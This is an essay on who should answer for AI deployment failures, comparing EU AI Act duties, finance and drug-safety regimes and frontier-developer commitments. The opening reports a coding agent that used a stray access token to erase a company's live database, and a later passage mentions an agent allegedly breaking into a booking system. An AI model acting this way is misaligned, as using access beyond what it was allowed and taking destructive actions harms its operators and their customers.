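Small deployers are the least able to protect themselves. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to erase the storage holding the live database. A strict rule of deployer responsibility would make PocketOS alone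 answerable to its customers. There is some reason for that, because the company could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. But PocketOS had no say in how Anthropic trained the model, and a small firm is unlikely to have anyone whose job is to anticipate what a coding agent might do with a stray file. Even hospitals, which are much larger, often don't test the AI tools they buy.

Liability can also discourage the monitoring it is meant to encourage. An organization that checks its system carefully produces evidence of faults and then has to act on it, while one that hardly looks can say it didn't know. Reed and colleagues warn that organizations will "naturally prefer ignorance" when they would learn of a problem too late to prevent the harm but early enough to be blamed for it. The problem also arises when several regulators oversee one organization. A bank that finds bias because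 a financial regulator made it look may produce evidence that the data protection authority can use against it.

One remedy is to make the deployer liable whether or not it knew. Neither German injunction depended on showing that the company was at fault, so ignorance would have been no excuse. Even then, a company can still benefit from keeping no logs, because without them it is harder to prove what its system did. Lawmakers would also need to require logs or count missing logs against the company.

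### Asking for evidence or declining to buy

Supporters reply that a hospital doesn't have to buy an assistant. If the integrator won't say how it tests new model versions, or promise to give notice of them, the hospital can have its doctors keep writing their own replies. Deployers that have to pay for failures will ask harder questions before buying, and suppliers will have to give better answers or lose customers. On this view, a hospital should turn down a contract that leaves it with a risk it can't control.

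British finance provides some support for this. The Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to obtain certain terms when they outsource important work. The supplier must disclose any development that could materially affect its ability to do the job, cooperate with the regulator, and give the firm and its auditors access to data and premises. According to Reed and colleagues, these rules have led suppliers to offer special terms for financial customers. Because the rules bind all the firms, a supplier can't avoid the terms by finding a less demanding bank. Most hospitals and small businesses aren't covered by such a rule, so a supplier can easily turn down one that asks for more than other customers do.

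The UK can directly regulate suppliers that are too important for contracts to be enough. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Designated suppliers must assess themselves every year and take part in tests and incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expect the major model developers to become candidates once financial firms depend on them. But the regime aims to prevent disruption to the whole system, so a developer could meet its requirements while one bank's agent kept rejecting valid complaints.

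Declining to buy is also harder when the AI arrives as a new feature in software the hospital already depends on. The hospital may be able to switch the feature off, but if it can't, refusing it would mean replacing the entire records system.

Asking for evidence works only if the buyer knows what to ask for, and Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on this. Such guidance would help a hospital ask about known faults and upcoming changes. But if the drafts go wrong only when a particular model reads that hospital's own record templates, the developer has no evidence of the fault to share. The hospital's staff would have to discover it by monitoring the assistant in use, and they might still need the developer's help to fix it.

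## The case for dividing duties by role

If the law makes either the developer or the hospital responsible for everything, that organization will have some duties it can't carry out. The law could instead give each organization the duties it is best placed to perform. The hospital would check the drafts and stop using them if they became dangerous. The integrator would gather reports from all its hospitals and repair the product, and the developer would explain the model's limits and announce any changes to the model.

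Dividing duties by role can also be cheaper. Suppose a developer changes its model four times a year without telling anyone, and 500 hospitals each rerun a set of test messages every week to catch the changes. At $200 a run, the tests cost $5.2 million a year. If the developer announced its changes, each hospital would need only four runs a year to check them, for a total of $400,000. The hospitals would still need some regular checks, because drift comes without an announcement. If the hospitals had to pay for all the harm, they would have a reason to run the tests, but the developer would have little reason to announce its changes.

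Lawmakers then have to decide who gets which duty. The law article *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* builds on four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In the hospital's case, these principles conflict. The developer is the most capable of changing the model but can't foresee every use of it. The cloud platform earns money from each request but has little control over what the model writes. Since no single principle settles who should be responsible, duties have to be divided task by task.

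### What the EU AI Act asks of each party

The EU's AI Act divides duties by role. One of its recitals, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 85*, calls for "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since July 27, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) summarizes the changes.

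Most of the Act's duties after launch concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas that count, such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, as some medical devices do. Drafting replies to patients isn't clearly in any of the listed areas, so the assistant would probably be high-risk only if it were a medical device of that kind. If it isn't, most of these duties don't apply to the hospital or the integrator.

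If the system is high-risk, its provider under the Act is the company that puts it on the market, which here means the integrator. The developer is the provider of the model, a separate role with its own duties.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must use and monitor the assistant according to its instructions, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the assistant presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and promptly tell the integrator or distributor, as well as the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale). After a serious incident, it must tell the integrator immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authority.

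The integrator has the longer job. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, it must collect and analyze data, some of which may come from hospitals, on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, it must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 73* also requires it to report serious incidents to the authority. It must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The integrator can send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate and correct the fault, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause without first telling the authorities.

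Companies can also change roles. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a reseller or deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. For example, if a hospital's personnel department built a tool on a general chat assistant to filter job applicants, the hospital would take on all of a provider's duties.

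The first provider stops being the provider of that system but still has to help. Since the July amendments, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A company can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The first provider may not know that it has lost the role, because the Act doesn't appear to require the modifier to tell it, according to Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE.

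### Which duties apply already

Most of these duties are not yet enforceable. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Duty | Who has it in the hospital example | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Inform companies that build on the model (Article 53) | Developer | Since August 2, 2025; from August 2, 2027 for older models |
| Track and report serious incidents involving the most powerful models (Article 55) | Developer | Same dates |
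| Agree on help and information (Article 25) | Integrator and its suppliers | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems covered by product safety law |
| Monitor, notify and suspend (Article 26) | Hospital | Same dates as Article 25 |
| Collect performance data (Article 72) | Integrator | Formally since August 2, 2026 |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Integrator | Formally since August 2, 2026 |

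The two later dates come from *Article 113* as amended. The last two rows are odd. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the EU postponed the part of the Act containing Articles 25 and 26 but kept the original date for the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73. Articles 72 and 73 concern high-risk systems, but the rules that define those systems were also postponed, so an integrator could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor yet.

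Older products get a further exemption. If the integrator launches the assistant before the high-risk rules apply, the rules will cover it only once its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. It isn't clear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant design change. If it does, the exemption won't last long when the model's developer retires models every year or two.

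### What the developer owes

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document its capabilities and limitations for companies that want to build on it, and to keep the document up to date. This is the main duty already in force for informing those companies. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026. Stieffatre's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* gave that date a year earlier, when the duties began. But the document describes the model in general, so it may include the fact that the model sometimes leaves out details but not how often this happens in 60-word replies to patients.

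Developers of the most powerful models have more duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

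Developers that sign the Code agree to monitor their models after release. Its suggested methods include collecting users' feedback, paying people who find faults, reading public forums and analyzing logs in ways that protect privacy. If the developer runs its own product on the model, it must monitor the model there too. The Code also sets out how a developer should divide these responsibilities among its own managers and staff.

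This monitoring is narrower than the hospital needs. It is meant to find systemic risks, and the four that every signatory must consider are help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, not a missing side effect. The Code also says the developer should report serious harm to a person's health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. But the developer would first have to hear about the patient, and under the Code it need only tell other companies and users about its reporting channels.

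Under the Code, post-market monitoring ends when the model is retired from the market. That seems sensible for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, since nobody can use it after it is retired. The rule works less well for an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it.

### One fault and its chain of notices

Suppose it is 2029 and every duty applies. On March 1 the developer releases a new version of the model that tends to leave side effects out of short replies. The integrator's product will switch to it in April.

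The integrator needs to know what has changed. Article 25 requires it to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its system's parts, and since July 2026 the article has listed AI models among those parts. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that European Parliament staff had agreed in March 2026 on a plan to extend the cooperation duties to model developers. But the integrator buys access from a cloud platform and has never dealt with the model's developer. CERRE (2025) describes such platforms as influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates".

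The Act's wording suggests that the integrator needs a separate agreement with the developer. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, recommends passing information along the existing contracts instead, which requires far fewer agreements. Suppose 200 integrators reach one model through three cloud platforms. If each integrator needs an agreement with its platform and another with the developer, that makes 400. Using the existing chain takes 203, with 200 between integrators and platforms and three between platforms and the developer. The drawback is that one platform that fails to forward a notice can leave dozens of integrators uninformed. Schnurr wrote before the July amendments, but those amendments don't settle how an integrator should get an agreement from a company it has no dealings with.

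If the notice does arrive, the integrator has to decide whether the new model is a "substantial modification", which would require a fresh assessment of the whole product. Schnurr treats such a swap as a borderline case. Much depends on whether the first assessment already allowed for it, so an integrator that described its future updates broadly there may be able to skip the new assessment. The integrator runs its old test messages and they pass, but none of them mentions the drug in question.

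In April the hospital starts using the new version. It follows the integrator's instructions for monitoring the assistant, tracking response times and the share of drafts that doctors use. Both look normal. The hospital's duty to suspend use begins only when it has reason to think there is a risk, and nobody has compiled the corrections that doctors are making by hand.

On May 10 a patient who received no warning ends up in the emergency room of another hospital, where staff have no reason to ask who wrote a message sent by a different clinic. If the patient complains to the first hospital in June, and someone there compares the draft with the chart, that hospital must suspend the assistant and send its notices. Under the Act, the 15 days run from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. It is unclear whether the hospital's knowledge starts the 15 days for the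 integrator or matters only when the hospital reports for itself.

If the hospital can't reach the integrator, it might have to take on the integrator's duties. Article 26 then applies Article 73 to the hospital "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), so the hospital would at least have to report the incident to the authority. This rule is useful because it keeps a silent supplier from blocking the report, but Article 26 doesn't specify how many days of unanswered calls are enough. The hospital would also lack the means to do the rest of the integrator's job, because it can turn the assistant off but can't work out what went wrong inside the model.

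Even if the integrator answers and reports in time, it needs records of what the model received and produced to investigate. Schnurr points out that companies using a model over the internet typically can't see the supplier's logs. Article 73 requires the integrator to cooperate with the authorities but places no equivalent duty on its suppliers. Whether the cloud platform and the developer have to help depends on the agreement under Article 25, which the integrator may not have.

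The same fault is probably affecting other hospitals. The authority must tell the Commission about the incident, but none of these four articles expressly requires the developer to warn its other customers. Schnurr proposes that suppliers share information about incidents found in other systems that use the same model.

If the assistant is high-risk because it is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as laws against discrimination. Reports of injuries fall under the separate rules on medical devices. The emergency room visit might therefore never lead to a report under Article 73, even though it seems like the kind of event the article is meant for.

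### Colorado and New York

*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026), a study of AI hiring systems, reviews two US laws on automated decisions that allow a rough comparison. Colorado's law gives developers and deployers parallel duties. It requires written impact assessments and notice to the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering a discriminatory outcome. The EU requires deployers to act much faster and to tell the supplier as well as the regulator. Sharma and Molamohammadi object that Colorado never defined what information an impact assessment needs, so a developer could hand over very little and still claim compliance. They describe the law as it stood in April 2026, when it was due to take effect that June. Later amendments may have changed both the duties and the date.

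New York City's law on automated hiring tools puts all the duties on employers. Since July 2023, employers that use these tools have had to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary, while the companies that sell the tools can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, so the compliance rate could be higher. Even so, the result is poor for a law that relies only on buyers, and it lends some support to giving sellers duties too.

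### When every part passes its own test

The hiring study also contains the best objection to dividing duties by role. A company may use one vendor's software to read résumés, another's to rank candidates, and a cutoff score it sets itself. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that each part can look fair while the whole system discriminates, because regulations "assign obligations by actor rather than by interaction".

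This can easily happen. Under a common US test, a selection process has an adverse impact if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | B's pass rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé reader | 800 pass | 720 pass | 90% |
| Ranking software | 400 pass | 324 pass | 90% |
| Employer's cutoff | 200 pass | 146 pass | 90% |
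| Whole process | 20% succeed | 14.6% succeed | 73% |

Every stage passes the test, but the process as a whole fails. Any one of the three parties could fix this by closing its own gap, which would raise the overall figure to 81%, but each can correctly say that either of the others could do so instead. Thompson rejected this excuse from government officials, yet a law that judges each stage separately seems to allow it.

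Sharma and Molamohammadi give a fictional example of such a dispute. An employer licenses a vendor's screening platform, which contains another firm's matching model. Eighteen months into the contract, the vendor buys that firm, and the version in use no longer matches the fairness documents. A recruiter notices that the system is rejecting too many people from certain groups. All the organizations have met their individual obligations, but the vendor blames the employer's cutoff, the employer blames the vendor's model, and nobody can see the choices the acquired firm made.

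The paper is a review of literature and law, so it can't show how often this happens. It also overstates the difficulty when it claims that even with full cooperation no single party could see enough to audit the whole system. If the employer in the table had data on which groups applicants belonged to, it could find the problem by counting each group at the start and the end. With full cooperation, an auditor could also run the same test résumés through every stage. The real obstacles seem to be the ones in the story, namely missing records, trade secrets and no agreement about who must fix what.

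Schnurr gives a medical example in which counting would be harder. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors in surgical care. One estimates each patient's risk before the operation, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to alert nurses afterward. The vendor of the risk system then releases an update, allowed for in its original assessment, that improves the estimates for elderly patients. The alert system hasn't changed, but it may do worse because it now receives scores unlike those it was tested on. Article 72 requires each provider to analyze interactions with other systems where relevant, but the vendor of the risk system may not know that the alert system exists.

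### Contracts and a lead party

Defenders of divided duties can answer that one organization should lead. The EU Act already assigns a lead for a single product, since the provider must ensure that the whole high-risk system meets the requirements, including the parts it bought. An integrator couldn't defend a discriminatory product by showing that each component had passed its own test. The answer is weaker when the customer assembles the system. In the surgery example, four companies are each the provider of one system, and Schnurr finds it unclear how to divide responsibility between them and whoever combined their products. The hospital is the obvious lead because only it deals with all four vendors, but it can't rewrite their software.

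Contracts can supply some of what the law leaves out. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend terms that state who corrects each kind of fault, how quickly, at whose expense, and how the parties will coordinate repairs that need several of them. They also want employers to decide in advance what results would make them suspend the system. They describe these proposals as untested starting points. Schnurr suggests that suppliers tell customers about changes without being asked, and that customers have a contact who can answer questions during an investigation. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms.

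Workable terms for the hospital's assistant might give the integrator 30 days' notice of a new model and require the cloud platform to forward that notice within two days. The hospital would send the integrator a weekly sample of doctors' corrections, and the integrator would test every new version on recent messages. In the example, the corrections would probably have revealed the missing side effects in April, before the patient was harmed. These duties would take some work, but much less than the weekly tests that hospitals need when nobody announces changes.

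Article 25 would help a small integrator get such terms, because the law will require its suppliers to sign some agreement, though the content is still open to negotiation. Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the integrator concerning the high-risk system, and would generally let them rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service. He worries that strict rules would otherwise spread to ordinary software companies that never meant to enter a high-risk market. The concern is fair for a search engine that an AI agent happens to consult. But on this reading the developer would owe the hospital's integrator nothing directly, and notice of a new model would depend on the cloud platform's own contract. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave the project support or comments. The views are Schnurr's own, though the direct-contract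 limit would suit a company that sells access to other firms' models.

Even good terms bind companies and not particular employees. The cloud platform could meet its two-day deadline by writing to the integrator's general support address, where the notice could go unread because no employee was assigned to check it.

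## The case for a named person who answers for each deployment

If nobody at the integrator reads the cloud platform's notice, both companies can keep to their contract while the hospital's patients get worse advice. Supporters of a named owner think any duty held only by an organization can fail this way. They want one identified person to answer for each deployment. That person would be responsible for monitoring it, have the power to change or stop it, and face consequences for neglecting it.

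### Why an organization's duty can go undone

Suppose a year without checks on the drafts gives the hospital a one in ten chance of paying a $500,000 settlement, an expected cost of $50,000. An analyst could do the checks for $20,000 a year, so the hospital as a whole should pay for them. But the $20,000 would come out of the informatics department's budget, while a settlement would come out of the hospital's general funds. The head of informatics can balance her budget more easily if she leaves the checks to someone else, and so can the heads of quality and pharmacy. The hospital's legal liability therefore doesn't give anyone who works there a good reason to act.

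This is the volunteer's dilemma again, with departments in place of companies. Naming an owner changes one person's incentives. If the checks are part of the head of informatics's job and her next promotion depends on them, she has a reason to argue for the $20,000.

She needs the power to turn the assistant off as well as the task. Otherwise she will report missing side effects every week and the drafts will still go out. The hospital's chief executive has that power but may never have heard of the assistant. Michigan's unemployment agency had both the task and the power when its computer system wrongly flagged people for fraud, but the false accusations brought in money, so the agency had little to lose by letting them continue.

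Even a skilled and willing staff can leave an important task undone. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice described this problem at the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they praised the Office's employees but complained that urgent deadlines take up their time, so no one is assigned to follow the newest AI research and work out how the Office should respond. The experts were arguing for a bigger Office, which gave them a reason to stress the gap, but they had also worked with its staff for nine months.

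Naming an owner also makes problems easier to report. A doctor with two and a half minutes per message won't write a report to "the hospital", but she might forward a bad draft to a colleague she knows. It also weakens two of the excuses that Thompson examined. The owner couldn't truthfully say "It's not my job", and "I didn't know" would be a weak excuse because finding out was part of the job.

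One objection to naming an owner is that everyone else may stop looking for problems. A doctor who used to report odd drafts may assume the owner has already seen them. A hospital could also give the title to a junior employee who can't turn the model off, and then blame that employee when a patient gets hurt. Supporters can reasonably answer that this would be ownership in name only, because a real owner also needs information, authority, resources, a duty to answer for the result, and a successor. But many proposals don't meet that standard, because they provide little more than a name.

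### Four jobs that share the name "owner"

Proposals for named owners also tend to mix up four different jobs.

| Job | What the person answers for | What the person does about the missing side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | One kind of risk across a whole company | Makes sure that the hospital has a policy on AI errors |
| Model owner | One model, wherever customers use it | Finds out why the model shortens its answers and has it retrained |
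| Deployment owner | One system, in one use, at one deployer | Compares drafts with charts and turns the drafts off |
| Certifying executive | A signed statement that the company followed the rules | Signs that the required checks took place |

Since 2002, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies to certify their financial reports personally. An executive who signs a false certificate can go to prison. But if a similar rule covered AI deployments, an executive could truthfully certify that a hospital ran all its required checks on a model in a month when those checks missed a problem.

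The risk owner and the model owner could also do their jobs well that month. The hospital's policy might be excellent, and the model might perform better on average than the previous version. But only the deployment owner is responsible for knowing what this assistant is telling these patients.

Suppose a law made every hospital appoint an "AI owner", and one hospital uses 40 AI tools. If the owner spent an entire 40-hour week on monitoring, each tool would get an hour. This person would really be a risk owner for the hospital as a whole, though lawmakers might believe they had given an individual tool, such as a drafting assistant, an owner. Forty deployments wouldn't need forty new employees, because a pharmacist could look after the five tools that concern drugs, but somebody would have to assign the tools.

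The jobs also depend on each other. The deployment owner can protect patients at one hospital today, but only the developer's model owner can remove the flaw for all the other hospitals.

### Senior managers in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is probably the best-known attempt to assign an organization's duties to named people. In 2013, after the financial crisis and the rigging of the Libor interest rate, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The regime began with banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

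A regulator has to approve a senior manager before that person takes up the post. The firm submits a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the manager answers for. Banks also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so a regulator can look for parts of the business that no one covers. The certification part of the regime applies to less senior staff who could still do serious harm. As designed, the regime left firms to certify each year that those staff were fit for their jobs.

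The regulator can fine or ban a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and that the manager failed to take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop it. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016.

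Suppose the bank's AI agent starts rejecting valid complaints after a model change, and the head of customer service has complaints in her statement of responsibilities. If she had someone read 50 rejections a week and turned the agent off when they looked wrong, she would probably not be held at fault, even though some customers lost money. If she never asked for a sample, she couldn't defend herself by saying that nobody had told her about the problem.

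This test partly addresses the worry about scapegoats, because a manager isn't held responsible for every fault. Organizations sometimes prefer not to look for faults they would then have to answer for, and the test may help with this too. A bank's records of faults can be used against it, but a manager can use records of her checks to defend herself, so at least one person at the bank has a reason to keep them. Those records would not help a manager who saw the problem and did nothing.

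The regime mostly divides responsibility by business area. One manager might answer for all of a bank's branches, websites and call centers, and for the dozens of AI systems used in them. British regulators also expect larger banks to make a senior manager responsible for overall model risk management. A firm could list a single AI system in a manager's statement of responsibilities, but the regime doesn't generally require it.

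### Model owners in American banks

In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance, SR 11-7, that described a "model owner" who was accountable for an individual model's use and performance. They also told banks to keep an inventory of their models, including the names of the people responsible for developing and validating them. Banks often built the models they used, so a model owner did much of what a deployment owner would do. With a frontier model, one company usually builds the model and another uses it.

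The regulators replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that sound practices "delineate the individual(s) responsible for key activities", from development through monitoring, but its passage on roles doesn't mention a model owner. The guidance describes model inventories as common industry practice. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices.

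A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are expected to use their existing risk practices to choose suitable controls for them. A large bank could therefore follow the guidance in full and have named people responsible for a long-established credit-scoring formula, but nobody named for the agent that answers complaints. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026), a consultancy's analysis, reports that the regulators were planning to ask for information about generative and agentic AI. That is an early step, so new guidance may take some time.

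The revised guidance nevertheless contains a good argument for deployment owners. It points out that similar models can pose different risks at two banks, and that even a sound model is risky if a bank misuses it. An owner who answers only for the model could miss both problems. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who are independent of the model and have enough standing to get it changed. A deployment owner needs such criticism too, since someone who spent a year bringing an assistant into the hospital may be slow to notice that it has got worse.

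### The drug safety post

European drug law creates a post whose work is closer to monitoring an AI system after launch. Trials before approval can miss a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000, so companies must keep looking for harm after a drug goes on sale. Regulators call this work pharmacovigilance. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, every company that holds an EU license to sell a medicine must have "permanently and continuously" at its disposal a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance. That person must live and work in the EU, and the company must give regulators the person's name and contact details.

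A 2012 implementing regulation requires the company to give the qualified person enough authority to influence its safety work, and access to a master file that describes its whole monitoring system. A qualified person without medical training must have help from someone who has it. The company also needs enough trained staff, and the master file must explain who takes over when the qualified person is away.

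The rules therefore cover most of what an owner needs, although the company and the regulators still decide whether to withdraw a drug. But one qualified person can be responsible for dozens of drugs, and works for the company that sells them. The rules don't create a similar post at each hospital that prescribes the drugs. This matters less for a pill, which has the same ingredients at every hospital. An AI assistant behaves differently with each hospital's prompts and record templates, so a qualified person at the integrator could easily miss a fault that affects only one hospital. Copying the drug rules would give the product a good owner, but each hospital would still need an owner for its own deployment.

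### What frontier developers have to assign

Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice is the most detailed attempt to assign responsibility inside a frontier AI developer. Companies that sign the Code divide up the work of managing systemic risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. The executives who run the activities that create these risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, are responsible for managing them and for responding to serious incidents. They delegate parts of this work to the managers of particular products.

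A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and must not also run research or product development. A board committee oversees the whole system. The head of internal audit or someone similar gives the board assurance that the system is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate. Companies don't have to use exactly this structure, but those that do are presumed to have met the requirement to define responsibilities.

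Making the head of product an owner is sensible, because she is the person most tempted to launch too early and has the power to delay. The Code also requires that the people responsible get suitable staff, money, information and computing power, and that management oversee how the company allocates them.

But the head of product owns only systemic risks, not faults like the missing side effect. The safety chapter covers models but not the finished systems that other companies build with them, although developers should take foreseeable uses of other software into account. Developers tell the AI Office how they have allocated responsibility, but Commitment 8 doesn't require them to give the hospital anyone's name, and it doesn't cover what should happen when an owner leaves.

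An earlier print of New York's RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have required large developers to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". An outside auditor would have reported every year on whether the company had given those people real power. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops both requirements and instead calls for large developers to describe their "internal governance practices".

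The final act does require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give the state the names of a main contact and two back-ups, who are responsible for receiving questions from government. A lawyer with no influence over the model could do that job. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed, but not their contacts' details. Members of the public get "a mechanism" for communicating with the developer, and a web form would probably be enough. The company pays any fines, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

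California's SB 53 uses nearly the same language. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* says a large developer's published safety framework must describe its internal governance practices, among other things, so a company could apparently comply by describing a committee. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the law's purpose as greater transparency, so it may be unfair to expect the law to assign jobs. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles, including accountability and governance, and finds only partial or vague alignment. Another set of principles might have produced a better result, but it is hard to see how any test for named owners could.

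### The promises to the White House

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives all the reports.

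In early December, the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump has called the accord morally binding.

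Like Commitment 8, the accord has a board committee at the top and outside auditors, but it has no equivalent of the head of product who owns the risk. Alerts can go unread in a team of ten, as they can across ten departments, if each member thinks a colleague is reading them. Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud platforms sell access to other companies' models, aren't among the six signatories. So the accord doesn't cover the hospital in the example, or even the vendor.

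### Responsibility charts and agent identifiers

Organizations can adopt a responsibility matrix without waiting for a law. The matrix lists tasks down one side and people or departments across the top. The most common version, RACI, records who does each task, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. By convention, each task has one accountable person. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, used RACI in its 2024 guidance on organizations' responsibilities for AI.

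In the hospital's matrix, a pharmacist might compare drafts with patients' charts, with the head of informatics accountable for the result. The integrator's product manager could be accountable for testing new versions of the model. Filling in the matrix would probably reveal that nobody had planned to tell the hospital about those versions, and finding such gaps is a good reason to make one. But a matrix contains only the tasks that the people making it thought of. It also gives nobody any power, and the hospital can put the developer's name in it without the developer's agreement.

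Agent identifiers let people trace an AI system back to a responsible party. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that people who deal with it can use to look up information about it. Similarly, an aircraft identifier can pick out one particular plane as well as its type. After an incident, an investigator could find out whom to investigate, and someone facing a malfunctioning agent could find out whom to ask to shut it down.

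This could have helped in the Australian case in which an agent allegedly broke into a fitness club's booking system. The club could have looked up the agent and called whoever was running it. An identifier can therefore point to someone outside the developer, unlike Commitment 8 and the two state laws. It is less useful for the hospital's patients, who receive a message from their doctor and may not know that AI wrote part of it. The record may also list only a company's general support address, where messages may again go unread.

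### How far the names reach

The table scores each scheme on what its text assigns to the responsible person. A fine on the company alone doesn't count as making that person answerable.

| Scheme | Information | Authority | Resources | Duty to answer | Successor | Who has the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Manager of a business area |
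| US bank guidance (2026) | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Bank staff, but not for generative AI |
| EU drug safety post | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | One person for the company that sells the drug |
| Commitment 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | The developer's executives and managers |
| RAISE Act | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Three contacts for the developer |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | No | No | Nobody in particular |
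| White House accord | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | The developer's team and board committee |
| Responsibility matrix | No | No | No | Partly | No | Whoever the organization lists |
| Agent identifier | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Whoever the record lists |

Some of these scores are debatable. A British senior manager gets only "partly" for information because the regime expects her to ask for it but doesn't guarantee that an outside supplier will provide it. Commitment 8 gets "partly" for the duty to answer because the owner answers to the company's own board, and the Code is voluntary. The RAISE Act's two back-up contacts count toward its score for a successor, though they would take over very little.

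The older schemes score better, perhaps because they followed scandals and decades of experience with drugs and banks. But they too assign responsibility for a business area, a bank's own model or a set of medicines. None of the nine schemes requires an owner for an individual deployment of a frontier model. The four written for frontier AI (Commitment 8, the RAISE Act, SB 53 and the accord) don't name anyone outside the developer.

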